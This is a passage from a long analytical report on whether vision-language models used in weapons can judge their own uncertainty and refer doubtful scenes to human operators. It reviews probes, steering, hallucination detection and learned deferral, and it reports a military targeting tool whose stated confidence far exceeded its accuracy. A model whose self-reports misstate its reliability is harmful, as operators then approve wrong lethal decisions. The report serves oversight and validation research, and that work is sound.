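A model can learn from labelled examples which kinds of question it gets wrong, at least when new questions resemble those examples. A military that trained a drone's model on the model's past misreadings of repair crews might therefore get useful warnings about similar crews. It would have less reason to expect a warning about villagers burying a dead animal if the examples included nothing like that scene. The study used small, compressed models that answered factual questions without reasoning first, so larger models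 might generalize further.

### Why stated confidence omits the signal

Operators may see only the confidence that a model states in words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied why this stated confidence leaves out information that a probe can find inside the model. The study used three families of text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

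In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

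That is close to no relationship, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The two scores could still be correlated, because activations can vary together along perpendicular directions.

Miao and Ungar also compared two directions in the model's activations, one calculated from the averages for high and low confidence and the other from the averages for high and low accuracy. The similarity between them depended heavily on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Ferdous's prompt for VLMs also asked for an answer and a confidence number together. If the same effect occurs in VLMs, a designer should request the two separately.

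Steering, which adds a multiple of the confidence direction to a model's activations, changes the confidence the model states. Depending on the multiple, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% without steering. Miao and Ungar then used a probe to estimate accuracy and steered the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This could help a person who reads the stated confidence, but a weapon's software could use the probe's estimate directly. Steering also can't correct a wrong estimate from the probe.

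In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried training instead of steering. The model, Gemma 3 4B, answered trivia questions. Probes separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on where they read the activations, but its stated confidence reached only 0.55. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each training question, counted how many were right, and trained the model to state a matching confidence.

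Cacioli's preregistered plan excluded questions whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This left almost no examples of low confidence. The model learned to state high confidence nearly every time, and its AUROC fell to 0.51.

When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions but reached only 0.62 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. The model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%, and 23% of its trivia answers at 95% were wrong. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%. This follow-up was exploratory and used one small model, but the failed first attempt indicates that teaching a model to express doubt requires examples of its failures. For a model used in a weapon, confident misreadings are the hardest failures to collect.

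### Steering a VLM towards abstention

*Dr. No* applies steering to the decision to abstain, using LLaVA-1.6, an open 7B model. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It looks for features that are more active when the model correctly chooses "Unanswerable" and others that are more active when the model correctly answers. It then strengthens the first group and weakens the second before the model responds to a new question.

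The table shows results on UNK-VQA, where "Unanswerable" was one of the options. The harmonic mean is low if either of the other two numbers is low, so a model can't get a high score by always abstaining.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions caught | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
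| Best confidence threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Steering was the best of these methods, but it beat a confidence threshold by only 1.4 points. A simpler form of steering, without the sparse autoencoder, reached 38.2%. The prompt made this model refuse nearly everything, whereas in Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests, a prompt to check the evidence improved Claude's abstention with little downside. A designer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

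The benefit of steering also depended on why a question was unanswerable. On MM-UPD, the researchers counted how often the model both answered a solvable question and abstained on its unsolvable version. When the question didn't fit the image, steering raised this share from 53.4% to 57.6%, higher than with any confidence threshold they tried. When the right option was missing, steering raised it from 24.6% to 30.2%, but a simple threshold reached 41.3%. The right option is also missing for a drone that must label archaeologists as either a "repair crew" or a "bomb team". The researchers conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention.

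Steering is also poorly suited to confident misreadings. The researchers identified the abstention features using questions on which the model had correctly abstained, and the main version of their method steers more strongly when those features are already active. This can amplify existing doubt, but it would do little or nothing to correct a misreading that activates none of the features.

### Checking whether the answer came from the picture

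A different approach is to check whether the model used the image at all. Asadi and colleagues showed that models describe images they never received, and a model could similarly ignore an image that is attached. *Mirage Probes* looks for internal signs of this in two open VLMs, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar wording both times, and not mirage-like if it declined to answer without the image. So that the label did not depend on the topic, they paired slightly reworded versions of the same question that had produced different labels.

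On these pairs, simple probes of the models' main activations identified the label 57 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the response text scored 45 to 67%. The probes therefore detected information beyond the wording, though on one benchmark they did better by barely a percentage point.

Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 71 to 97%. But the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, so these probes had information from both runs. A designer willing to run the model twice could compare the two answers directly, without a probe. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that examines the image and confirms what the question suggested may give the same answer both times.

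The researchers suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may form a false internal picture and answer from that. Removing giveaway wording from the training data would help with the first cause but not the second. They present this as a hypothesis and describe their main result as correlational.

The Prelim Attention Score, or PAS, is a cheaper check that needs only one run. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, developed it at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida. When a VLM processes a word, it assigns attention weights to the image, the prompt and the words it has already written. These weights sum to one and control how much information each token contributes. PAS adds up the weights on the words already written:

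PAS = (1 / H) × Σ (attention to earlier output words)

The sum runs over those words and over the H attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights in the first layer. A high score suggests the model is inferring an object from its own caption. For instance, after writing "three men", "road" and "digging", it might add "shovel" because shovels often appear in such descriptions. Across three 7B models and two photo collections, PAS separated invented objects from real ones with an average AUROC of 0.85.

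A laboratory news release, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging, remote sensing and "other mission-relevant visual workflows". Hoang-Xuan and colleagues had tested it only on objects in open-ended descriptions, not on relations, attributes or answers to questions. The formula gives the first word of any response a PAS of zero, because no output words come before it. If a targeting program required a one-token answer, the score would always indicate the lowest risk of hallucination, whatever the picture showed.

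*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from Princeton, identifies a more basic problem. VLMs tend to mention large, obvious objects first and smaller, doubtful ones later, so invented objects also tend to come late. Using only a word's position in the caption to detect invented objects gave an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, almost as good as the 0.81 for PAS.

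The researchers tested whether PAS depended on position by deleting the sentences before an object's name, which lowered the score. Replacing those sentences with filler text kept the name in roughly the same place and hardly changed the score. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model they examined most closely, position accounted for about 98% of the drop. PAS also worked almost as well when they kept the caption but replaced the image with a blank grey one. When they told the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, PAS's performance fell to near chance.

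Measuring attention to the image doesn't necessarily solve this. Another score in the study adds up the attention on the image, and position accounted for about 93% of its drop. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) found that attention for invented objects is spread widely and that their names match no part of the image well, and it proposes a more detailed check based on these findings. The grey-image test would be an easy way to find out whether such a check depends on the picture.

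Some internal scores did depend on the image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that used all seven scores and the word's position had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone. But the advantage of scores based on activations or attention came mainly from objects that the model would have named even with a blank image. On errors that depended on the image, these scores did about as well as scores calculated from the output probabilities alone. Mistaking a clearly visible pipe for a rifle would usually depend on the image, and confidence based on output probabilities failed on Zhang's clear photographs.

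## Evidence from target recognition systems and from handing decisions to people

Researchers tested most of these methods on everyday pictures, without an operator to take the doubtful cases. Similar failures have occurred in military target recognition, where one tool was right about a quarter of the time but its own accuracy estimate was near 90%. Handing doubtful cases to a person can help, but the person tends to adopt some of the machine's errors and may have only seconds to decide.

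### Vision-language models as target recognizers

Automatic target recognition is the military term for software that finds and names objects, usually vehicles, in sensor data. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs could do this task without special training. A separate detector drew a box around anything that might be a vehicle, and the VLM named what was in each box.

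The table shows the models' accuracy on photographs of eight vehicle types at different distances. The models first described the vehicle, then chose from a list of labels. Guessing at random among the eight types would score 12.5%.

| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3 to 5 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 33% |
| CogVLM | 68% | 58% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49% | 47% | 17% |

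Distance affected accuracy far more than rain did. On computer-generated desert scenes, simulated rain lowered Claude's accuracy from 73% to 66%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 69% to 71%. All of these models are old, and current ones can probably name vehicles better. The study measured accuracy but not confidence, which is a more serious gap for a weapon meant to hand uncertain decisions to a person. The list of labels included "novel", which a designer could treat as a request for help, but the published results don't separate those answers from the rest.

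Accuracy alone is not enough, as one example shows. In a badly degraded picture, GPT-4o labelled a tank a boat and cited its curved hull and the water around it. The smaller LLaVA-Next did not identify any vehicle in the same picture. Both models failed, but a program could easily treat LLaVA-Next's missing answer as a reason to defer to a person, while GPT-4o's explanation would give an operator a reason to believe the wrong label.

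The detector can also lose a doubtful case before the VLM receives it. When Ranasinghe and colleagues gave their detector the names of unfamiliar vehicles, it often drew the right box but with a confidence of only a few hundredths or thousandths. Many systems discard such boxes to avoid false alarms. A weapon that did this would never refer those vehicles to a person, because the VLM would never receive them. The researchers avoided the problem by having the detector look for any "vehicle" and leaving the naming to the VLM.

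### Vehicles the classifier never learned

Researchers have been trying for longer to make radar systems reject unfamiliar objects. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radar echoes. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, used a standard set of these images covering ten types of vehicle. They trained a classifier on five types and tried to reject the other five by rejecting any image for which the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold.

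In the first test, the classifier was trained on a self-propelled howitzer and four armoured vehicles. The unfamiliar types were two tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The threshold separated the two groups fairly well. Lee and Kim then swapped the groups, training the classifier on the second five and testing whether it could reject the first five. This time the two groups' scores overlapped too much for the threshold to work well.

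The best threshold hardly changed between the two tests, so an engineer who looked only at its value would have had no warning. The researchers also chose each threshold using the test pictures, including those of unfamiliar vehicles. A military could not do this for vehicles it had never encountered. A single swap doesn't establish how often such methods fail, but it means that a supplier can't rely on tests with buses and tractors to show that a weapon will reject an excavator.

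### A targeting tool that was confidently wrong

The best-known military case dates from December 2021, when Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

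Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

Simpson's wording could mean either that the program's average confidence was 90% or that it was confident about 90% of its answers. In the first case, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points, the same gap Ferdous measured in a small VLM in severe darkness. Simpson did not describe the program's design, the number of pictures or how confidence was scored. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the test which change caused the failure.

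It is also unknown whether the correct quarter of the answers had higher confidence scores than the rest. If they did, a stricter threshold could have made the program usable. The case is good evidence that a military system can be badly overconfident after a change its operators might consider routine, but a single case is little guide to how common the problem is.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a similar change of setting. Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition project, had been trained on data from the Middle East and was of little use when American forces first applied it to Ukraine. People noticed the problem in time to fix it, and the military added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

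### DARPA's work on machines that assess their competence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme on this problem, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which is now complete. According to DARPA's *CAML*, the programme aimed to build learning systems that could identify the conditions they had learned under and estimate their chance of success in others, so that operators could decide how much autonomy to give them.

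The defence company BAE Systems built one of the systems. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a test of it on a neural network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated car. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance and predicted how well the network would do in each. If the network was likely to miss a nearby obstacle, the system suggested an alternative action.

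*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains the four measures that DARPA's programme used. "Coverage" here means something different than it does in selective prediction.

| Measure | What it checks | BAE's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Does the system identify the conditions that affect its competence? | above 95% |
| Correctness | Does it predict how the network will go about the task? | 90% |
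| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of performance accurately? | 80 to 99% |
| Reliability | Does the network meet the operator's requirements? | no figure published |

This approach has an advantage over a confidence score because it is based on the conditions rather than the network's own answer. A system that had learned how poorly the Air Force program performed from overhead could have warned the operator, whatever confidence the program reported. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* quotes BAE as saying that the first release of its software could detect an environment that a system had not been trained for.

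The published test is much easier than that claim suggests, because all the images came from one simulator and the researchers chose the conditions. A forecast for a condition also doesn't show which scenes within it the system will get wrong. Even a perfect forecast for dusk would give the scene with the misread repair crew the same score as every other dusk scene.

A machine can also revise its forecast during a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated delivery robot that reassessed its chances of success when its observations departed from its predictions. A drone that had identified the men as a bomb team, and so predicted they would bury the tube and leave, could lower its confidence in that interpretation if they connected the tube to a water main. This would catch the mistake only if, before the drone fired,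 the men did something the wrong interpretation didn't predict.

### Learning when a person would do better

A confidence threshold takes no account of who receives the doubtful case. *Learning to defer* is a training method that does. Engineers collect scenes with the correct answers and also record what a person answered for each one. The system learns to estimate two probabilities for a new scene: q, that its own answer is right, and h, that the person's answer would be right. If referring the case has no cost of its own, it defers when:

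h > q

Suppose the model reports 95% confidence that the men are burying a bomb. If it was right about only 70% of similar scenes in training, and people were right about 90%, the system should defer to a person. Learned deferral can catch a confident misreading that a confidence threshold would miss. But the new scene has to resemble the training examples, as with the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy.

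The rule can also fail when the machine and the person are both unreliable. At dusk, q might be 0.6 and h 0.5. The rule would then leave the decision to the machine, although nobody should attack on a 60% chance of being right. A weapon needs a third option, to hold fire, and a strict minimum chance of being right that applies to both the machine and the person.

The value of h can also change after training. Engineers would probably measure it with rested people looking at one frame at a time. An operator with twenty requests waiting may be much less accurate, and unless the system measures her workload, it will keep sending her cases as before.

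### Robots that ask, and robots that keep looking

In 2023, Ren and colleagues gave robots a rule for when to ask for help. A language model proposed several next actions and scored them, and the robot kept every action that passed a threshold set with conformal prediction. It acted if one action remained and asked a person if several did. A robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave would ask which bowl if a metal one and a plastic one were both on the table.

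This method handles ambiguous instructions well, because two actions then have similar scores. But when the model confidently misreads something, only one action scores above the threshold, so the robot doesn't ask for help. The conformal guarantee limits such errors only on average and only for familiar kinds of task.

More recent work has a robot gather evidence for itself. In *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (Srivastava, Diller and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot searched a grid containing ten objects for a target such as a red striped triangle. Some of the other objects shared features with the target. GPT-4o-mini judged blurred views of the objects, and the robot stopped when its confidence in one of them reached 95%. When the robot planned its route to reduce its uncertainty, it reached that threshold in 75 to 92.5% of trials, depending on the settings.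 In those trials, it picked the right object 88.6 to 97.1% of the time.

With the weakest of those settings, more than one in ten confident choices were wrong, despite the 95% threshold. Still, the method could suit a drone with time to spare. The drone could refer its unresolved searches to a person, and there would be fewer of them than if it had asked for help at the first doubt.

Two of its assumptions would be dangerous in a weapon. The first is that repeated looks at an object provide independent evidence. The robot multiplies the probabilities from successive looks, after reducing the weight of unreliable ones. At full weight, three looks that each give "rifle" 80% and "pipe" 20% combine to more than 98% for "rifle". This is reasonable if the looks are independent, but a model that mistakes a clearly visible pipe for a rifle will probably do so every time. The robot's confidence would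 then grow without any new evidence.

The robot also relies on there being exactly one target among the ten objects, so it has the same problem as the classifier with no label for archaeologists. If a drone followed this rule on a road with only repair crews, it would eventually select the crew that looked most like a bomb team.

### An Army controller for human involvement

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes a more direct design for sharing work between people and machines. A controller would set how many steps of an attack a person must check, based on the recognition software's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial.

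The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the researchers' example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". Each of the four combinations activates a rule with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule assigns minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) human involvement. If two rules assign moderate involvement, one assigns minimum and one assigns maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. The controller sets involvement to minimum if the average is below 0.25, maximum if it is above 0.75, and moderate in between.

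A person always authorizes the attack. The controller sets how much checking happens before the case reaches that person. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested it and recommended experiments as the next step.

The design depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy, which the Air Force program's did not. Its confidence of about 90 counts as high, and a commander whose troops were about to be overrun might also set a high tolerance for risk. The controller would then choose minimum human involvement for a program that was wrong three times in four, and the officer at the end would receive a target that no other person had checked. Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts also spot-check sensor data without a prompt from the software, to find targets it has missed. These checks could also expose confident misreadings.

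How well that last officer can check a target depends on the machine's claim about it. *From Reliability to Fit*, another Army War College publication, accepts reliability as a standard of trust for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify the identification. It argues that the challenge is different for generative AI used in intelligence analysis and planning. A VLM's claim that three men are burying a bomb is closer to intelligence analysis, because it concerns the men's intent.

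### What people do with a machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, produces two kinds of error. People act on a wrong recommendation, or they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A missed deferral can lead to the second kind, because even an excellent operator has no prompt to look at the school bus if the weapon never refers it to them.

The first kind is easier to measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, they had limited time for half the images.

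The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But after bad advice from the AI, experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, compared with 6 to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, so an expert who first said 30% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would tend to end up near 45%.

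Moving halfway towards independent advice is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are. But the weapon refers a frame to its operator when its own reading is doubtful, so she should give that reading less weight than usual. The pathologists had already judged every image on their own, whereas an operator who receives the caption with the frame has no earlier judgement to compare it with. A designer could help by showing her the frame first, recording her interpretation, and only then showing the machine's.

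People with relevant skills and a stake in the result seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on their own kind of work. When studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the strongest results came from paid online workers judging things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

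Military evidence is scarcer but supports the same conclusion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain this, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers filling in a survey for a small amount of course credit, in conditions very unlike an operations room during an attack.

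Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A weapon that rarely misinterprets a scene and rarely refers decisions to its operator could therefore leave the operator least prepared when human judgment is needed.

Telling people how competent a machine is can improve their decisions. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 online participants decided whether to authorize deliveries by a simulated robot that a pursuer might catch. Those who received the robot's reports on its likely outcome and the quality of its planning completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people adjusted how much control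 they took to match the robot's self-assessment.

Both results support handing decisions to people when the robot's report is accurate. They also suggest that a false report would mislead people, since people act on these reports. Israelsen and colleagues warn that such reports rest largely on the machine's own representation of the task, which may itself be untrustworthy.

### Ten seconds in a Patriot battery

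The standard military example of a person being formally in control is from March 2003, when an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq. ARI, drawing on a study by John Hawley, reports that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

The Army responded by putting launchers on standby, so that a crew would have to take a deliberate extra step before firing. Within days, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status as a precaution. This automatically started an engagement, and the battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

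These deaths are relevant to handing decisions to people, but they are not evidence about VLMs, because the Patriot ran on fixed rules. The second shootdown happened after the Army had added a human step, because the person taking that step was not thinking of what it would trigger. A weapon that defers to its operator would create a similar risk if the operator was unsure what it would do when she failed to reply.

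ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars, and working out why three men are digging could easily take longer than reading a traffic scene.

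Five seconds is also only half of the ten that ARI considers too short for the Patriot crews to have had real control, and ARI acknowledges that its figure is a bare minimum. The proposal would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay, and the Patriot could well be one of them. A minimum time would help most when there is no great hurry, as with the drone above the road.

### Too many referrals, or no link at all

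A referral takes up an operator's time whether or not the machine's reading was wrong. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one American corps, using software from Project Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A staff that small has few people to examine doubtful cases.

Suppose the software detects 1,000 possible targets an hour and refers 400 of them to ten analysts, who need two minutes for each. The analysts can review only 300 an hour, so the queue grows by 100 every hour. The analysts could cut their review time to 90 seconds per case, or the commander could lower the confidence threshold so that the software refers only 300 cases an hour. Either change would stop the queue from growing without giving anyone new information about the targets.

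Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold can overwhelm the analysts. With their dial, the commander can loosen the threshold, which is a legitimate way to accept more risk in an emergency but also an easy way to deal with a shortage of analysts. The temptation to do the latter would be greatest during a battle, when unusual scenes are probably most common.

Jamming removes the operator altogether. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, and also the situation in which a human safeguard is missing. If the weapon's owners let it act on its own reading when it can't reach her, every referral that fails to get through becomes a missed deferral. The effective rate is then:

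m + (1 − m) × j

Here m is the rate of missed deferrals with a working link, and j is the share of referrals that jamming blocks. A weapon that normally misses 10% of deferrals would miss 55% if jamming blocked half of its referrals. Out of ten misread buses, it would strike an average of 5.5 instead of one, even with a perfect operator. The enemy strongly influences j, so the weapon's owners can't set it in advance.

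### Compared with people alone

The strongest argument for the proposal is that soldiers also misread scenes, often with confidence. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Everyone on board the airliner would have been saved if the crew had trusted the system more.

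Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, argues in Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* that AI should decide whom to kill if it does so better than a person and the military has tested it well enough to be confident of that. The argument is fair, and it also applies to deferral.

The right comparison is between the human-machine team and people working alone. Let a be the share of referred misreadings that the operator wrongly approves. With a working link, and assuming that nobody attacks a bus the machine has read correctly, the school bus formula becomes:

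buses struck = B × e × [m + (1 − m) × a]

With 100 buses, of which the machine misreads ten:

| | Operator approves 20% of referred misreadings | Operator approves 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine refers nine of its ten misreadings | 2.8 buses struck | 9.1 |
| Machine refers one of its ten misreadings | 9.2 | 9.9 |

If soldiers working alone would mistake five of the 100 buses for armoured vehicles, only the team in the top left does better than them. A good deferral mechanism with an operator who approves by habit is about as harmful as a poor mechanism with a careful operator, so improving only one of the two achieves little.

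Evaluators also have to measure the operator's error rate on the cases the machine refers to her. These cases are harder than average, and she may see them alongside the machine's mistaken reading, so using her error rate on ordinary scenes would overstate how well she and the machine perform together.

Measured comparisons of this kind exist in medicine. The pathologists did better with the AI than without it, even counting the cases where its advice led them to abandon a correct answer. That result supports the case for human-machine teams, but the task was to estimate a percentage from a prepared slide, and no enemy was trying to deceive anyone. None of the military evidence here compares how often soldiers misjudge whether people are a threat when working alone and when working with a machine that defers to them, on the same scenes.

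Even if drones and soldiers made mistakes at the same rate, they would not be equally safe, because different soldiers tend to make different mistakes, and one may correct another. A thousand drones running the same model would probably all misread the same kind of repair crew in the same way, and keep doing so until somebody noticed.

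## How a weapon's self-assessment could be validated

Before a military buys a weapon that is meant to refer doubtful scenes to a person, it should find out how often the weapon fails to do so. Testers can measure this failure rate, but they need hundreds of thousands of scenes to verify that it is below a strict limit. The result applies only to the version of the model they tested and to scenes similar to those in the test.

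### The two rates to measure

Testers start with scenes that people have already interpreted. They run the system on these scenes with its threshold in place and calculate two rates:

m = misread scenes the system acts on / all misread scenes

d = clear scenes the system defers / all clear scenes

Validation could measure how often the system misses a deferral and how often it defers needlessly. A deferral is needless if the scene is clear, which here means that competent observers agree on it and the system reads it correctly.

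A buyer who looked at only one of these rates could end up with a useless weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks whose developers earn more if it catches every attack. They tune it until it raises so many false alarms that nobody can use it. A contract that rewarded only a low m would have the same effect.

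Testers should also report m separately for misreadings that would lead to an attack, because some missed deferrals, such as mistaking a tank for a bus and leaving it alone, kill no civilians.

Accuracy can't replace these rates, as the school bus example showed, and neither can calibration error. A model that reports 100% confidence in every scene and misreads one in 100 has an ECE of only 0.01, but its m is 100%. Models can also earn benchmark scores from giveaway cues in the questions, as the text-only model that beat radiologists did. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

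Because m is an average, it can be good overall even when it is bad at dusk. The Department of Defense advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because the errors of machine-learning models often follow no predictable distribution.

### How many scenes a test needs

Suppose the buyer wants 95% confidence that m is below 1 in 1,000. If m were exactly 1 in 1,000, the system would defer any given misread scene with probability 0.999, and would defer n independent ones in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. A clean record is convincing once luck would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

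0.999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 scenes that the system misreads, and the system must defer every one. If it misreads one scene in 100, the tester must label about 300,000 scenes to find that many. If five analysts each spent a minute on every scene, the labelling would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full-time. A more accurate model would require more scenes, about three million if it misread one in 1,000.

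A single failure increases the requirement by more than half:

| Missed deferrals in the test | Misread scenes needed | Total scenes, if it misreads 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,294 | about 629,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for no failures but extends the test to 4,742 scenes after seeing one would pass a system with an m of exactly 1 in 1,000 about 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%. If the developers instead fix the cause of the failure, they have a new system and the count starts again.

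A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with an m of 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, would fail it 78% of the time. A sensible buyer would therefore pay for a larger test that allows several failures.

Published tests are much smaller than this. In severe darkness, Ferdous's larger model deferred on all of the roughly 20 food photographs it misread, which is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that m is below about 14%.

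Limiting m to 0.1% protects against conditions in which the model suddenly gets much worse, provided m doesn't rise too. The limit is stricter than necessary if the system misreads only one scene in 100. It would then act wrongly in one scene in 100,000, a rate 100 times lower than the 0.1% that Chow's rule gave for the drone. An m of 10% would be enough to reach that 0.1%, and a tester could support it with only 29 misread scenes and no failures. But the share of scenes a system misreads can jump, as it did to about three in four for the Air Force's targeting program. At that rate, a system with an m of 10% would act wrongly in 7.5% of scenes, and one with an m of 0.1% would do so in less than 0.1%.

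Testers would need only about 15,000 scenes if they chose hard ones and the system misread one in five. But they might rely too heavily on dark, blurred frames, which are easy to collect and produce many misreadings. A good confidence score catches many of those misreadings, so the measured m would be too low for sharp pictures that the model misreads with confidence.

### Finding scenes nobody has thought of

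Testers can miss strange scenes because a random sample contains few of them and a list includes only those that somebody imagined. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, opponents and other factors could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Testers normally handle this by testing some conditions and estimating results for the rest, but a model may do well at two test points and fail between them. The department's AI guidebook warns that such estimates make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are.

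In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes an image-recognition program that had trouble with a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when a simulator showed them in unusual poses. She points out that a bus on its side is rare in traffic but normal on a battlefield. Current models would probably do better on those pictures, but it is still hard to predict which pictures will cause trouble.

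The best way to find confident errors is to pay people to look for them. A tester could offer a bounty for any clear scene that the system misreads with a confidence score above its threshold, and pay more for new kinds of error. Participants should include road workers, farmers and others familiar with the region, who know what villagers carry and why they dig. Software can also search a simulator for conditions where the model's output changes sharply, but it can't find activities that the simulator lacks.

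Bounties can't be used to estimate m, because the finds are not a random sample. But if two teams search separately, their finds can be used to estimate roughly how many kinds of confident error remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds, the other finds 30, and 10 of these are found by both. The second team found a quarter of the first team's kinds, so it may have found about a quarter of all kinds. That would put the total at 120, of which the two teams have found 60. The true total is probably higher, because this method assumes that every kind is equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones.

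### Deciding what the right answer was

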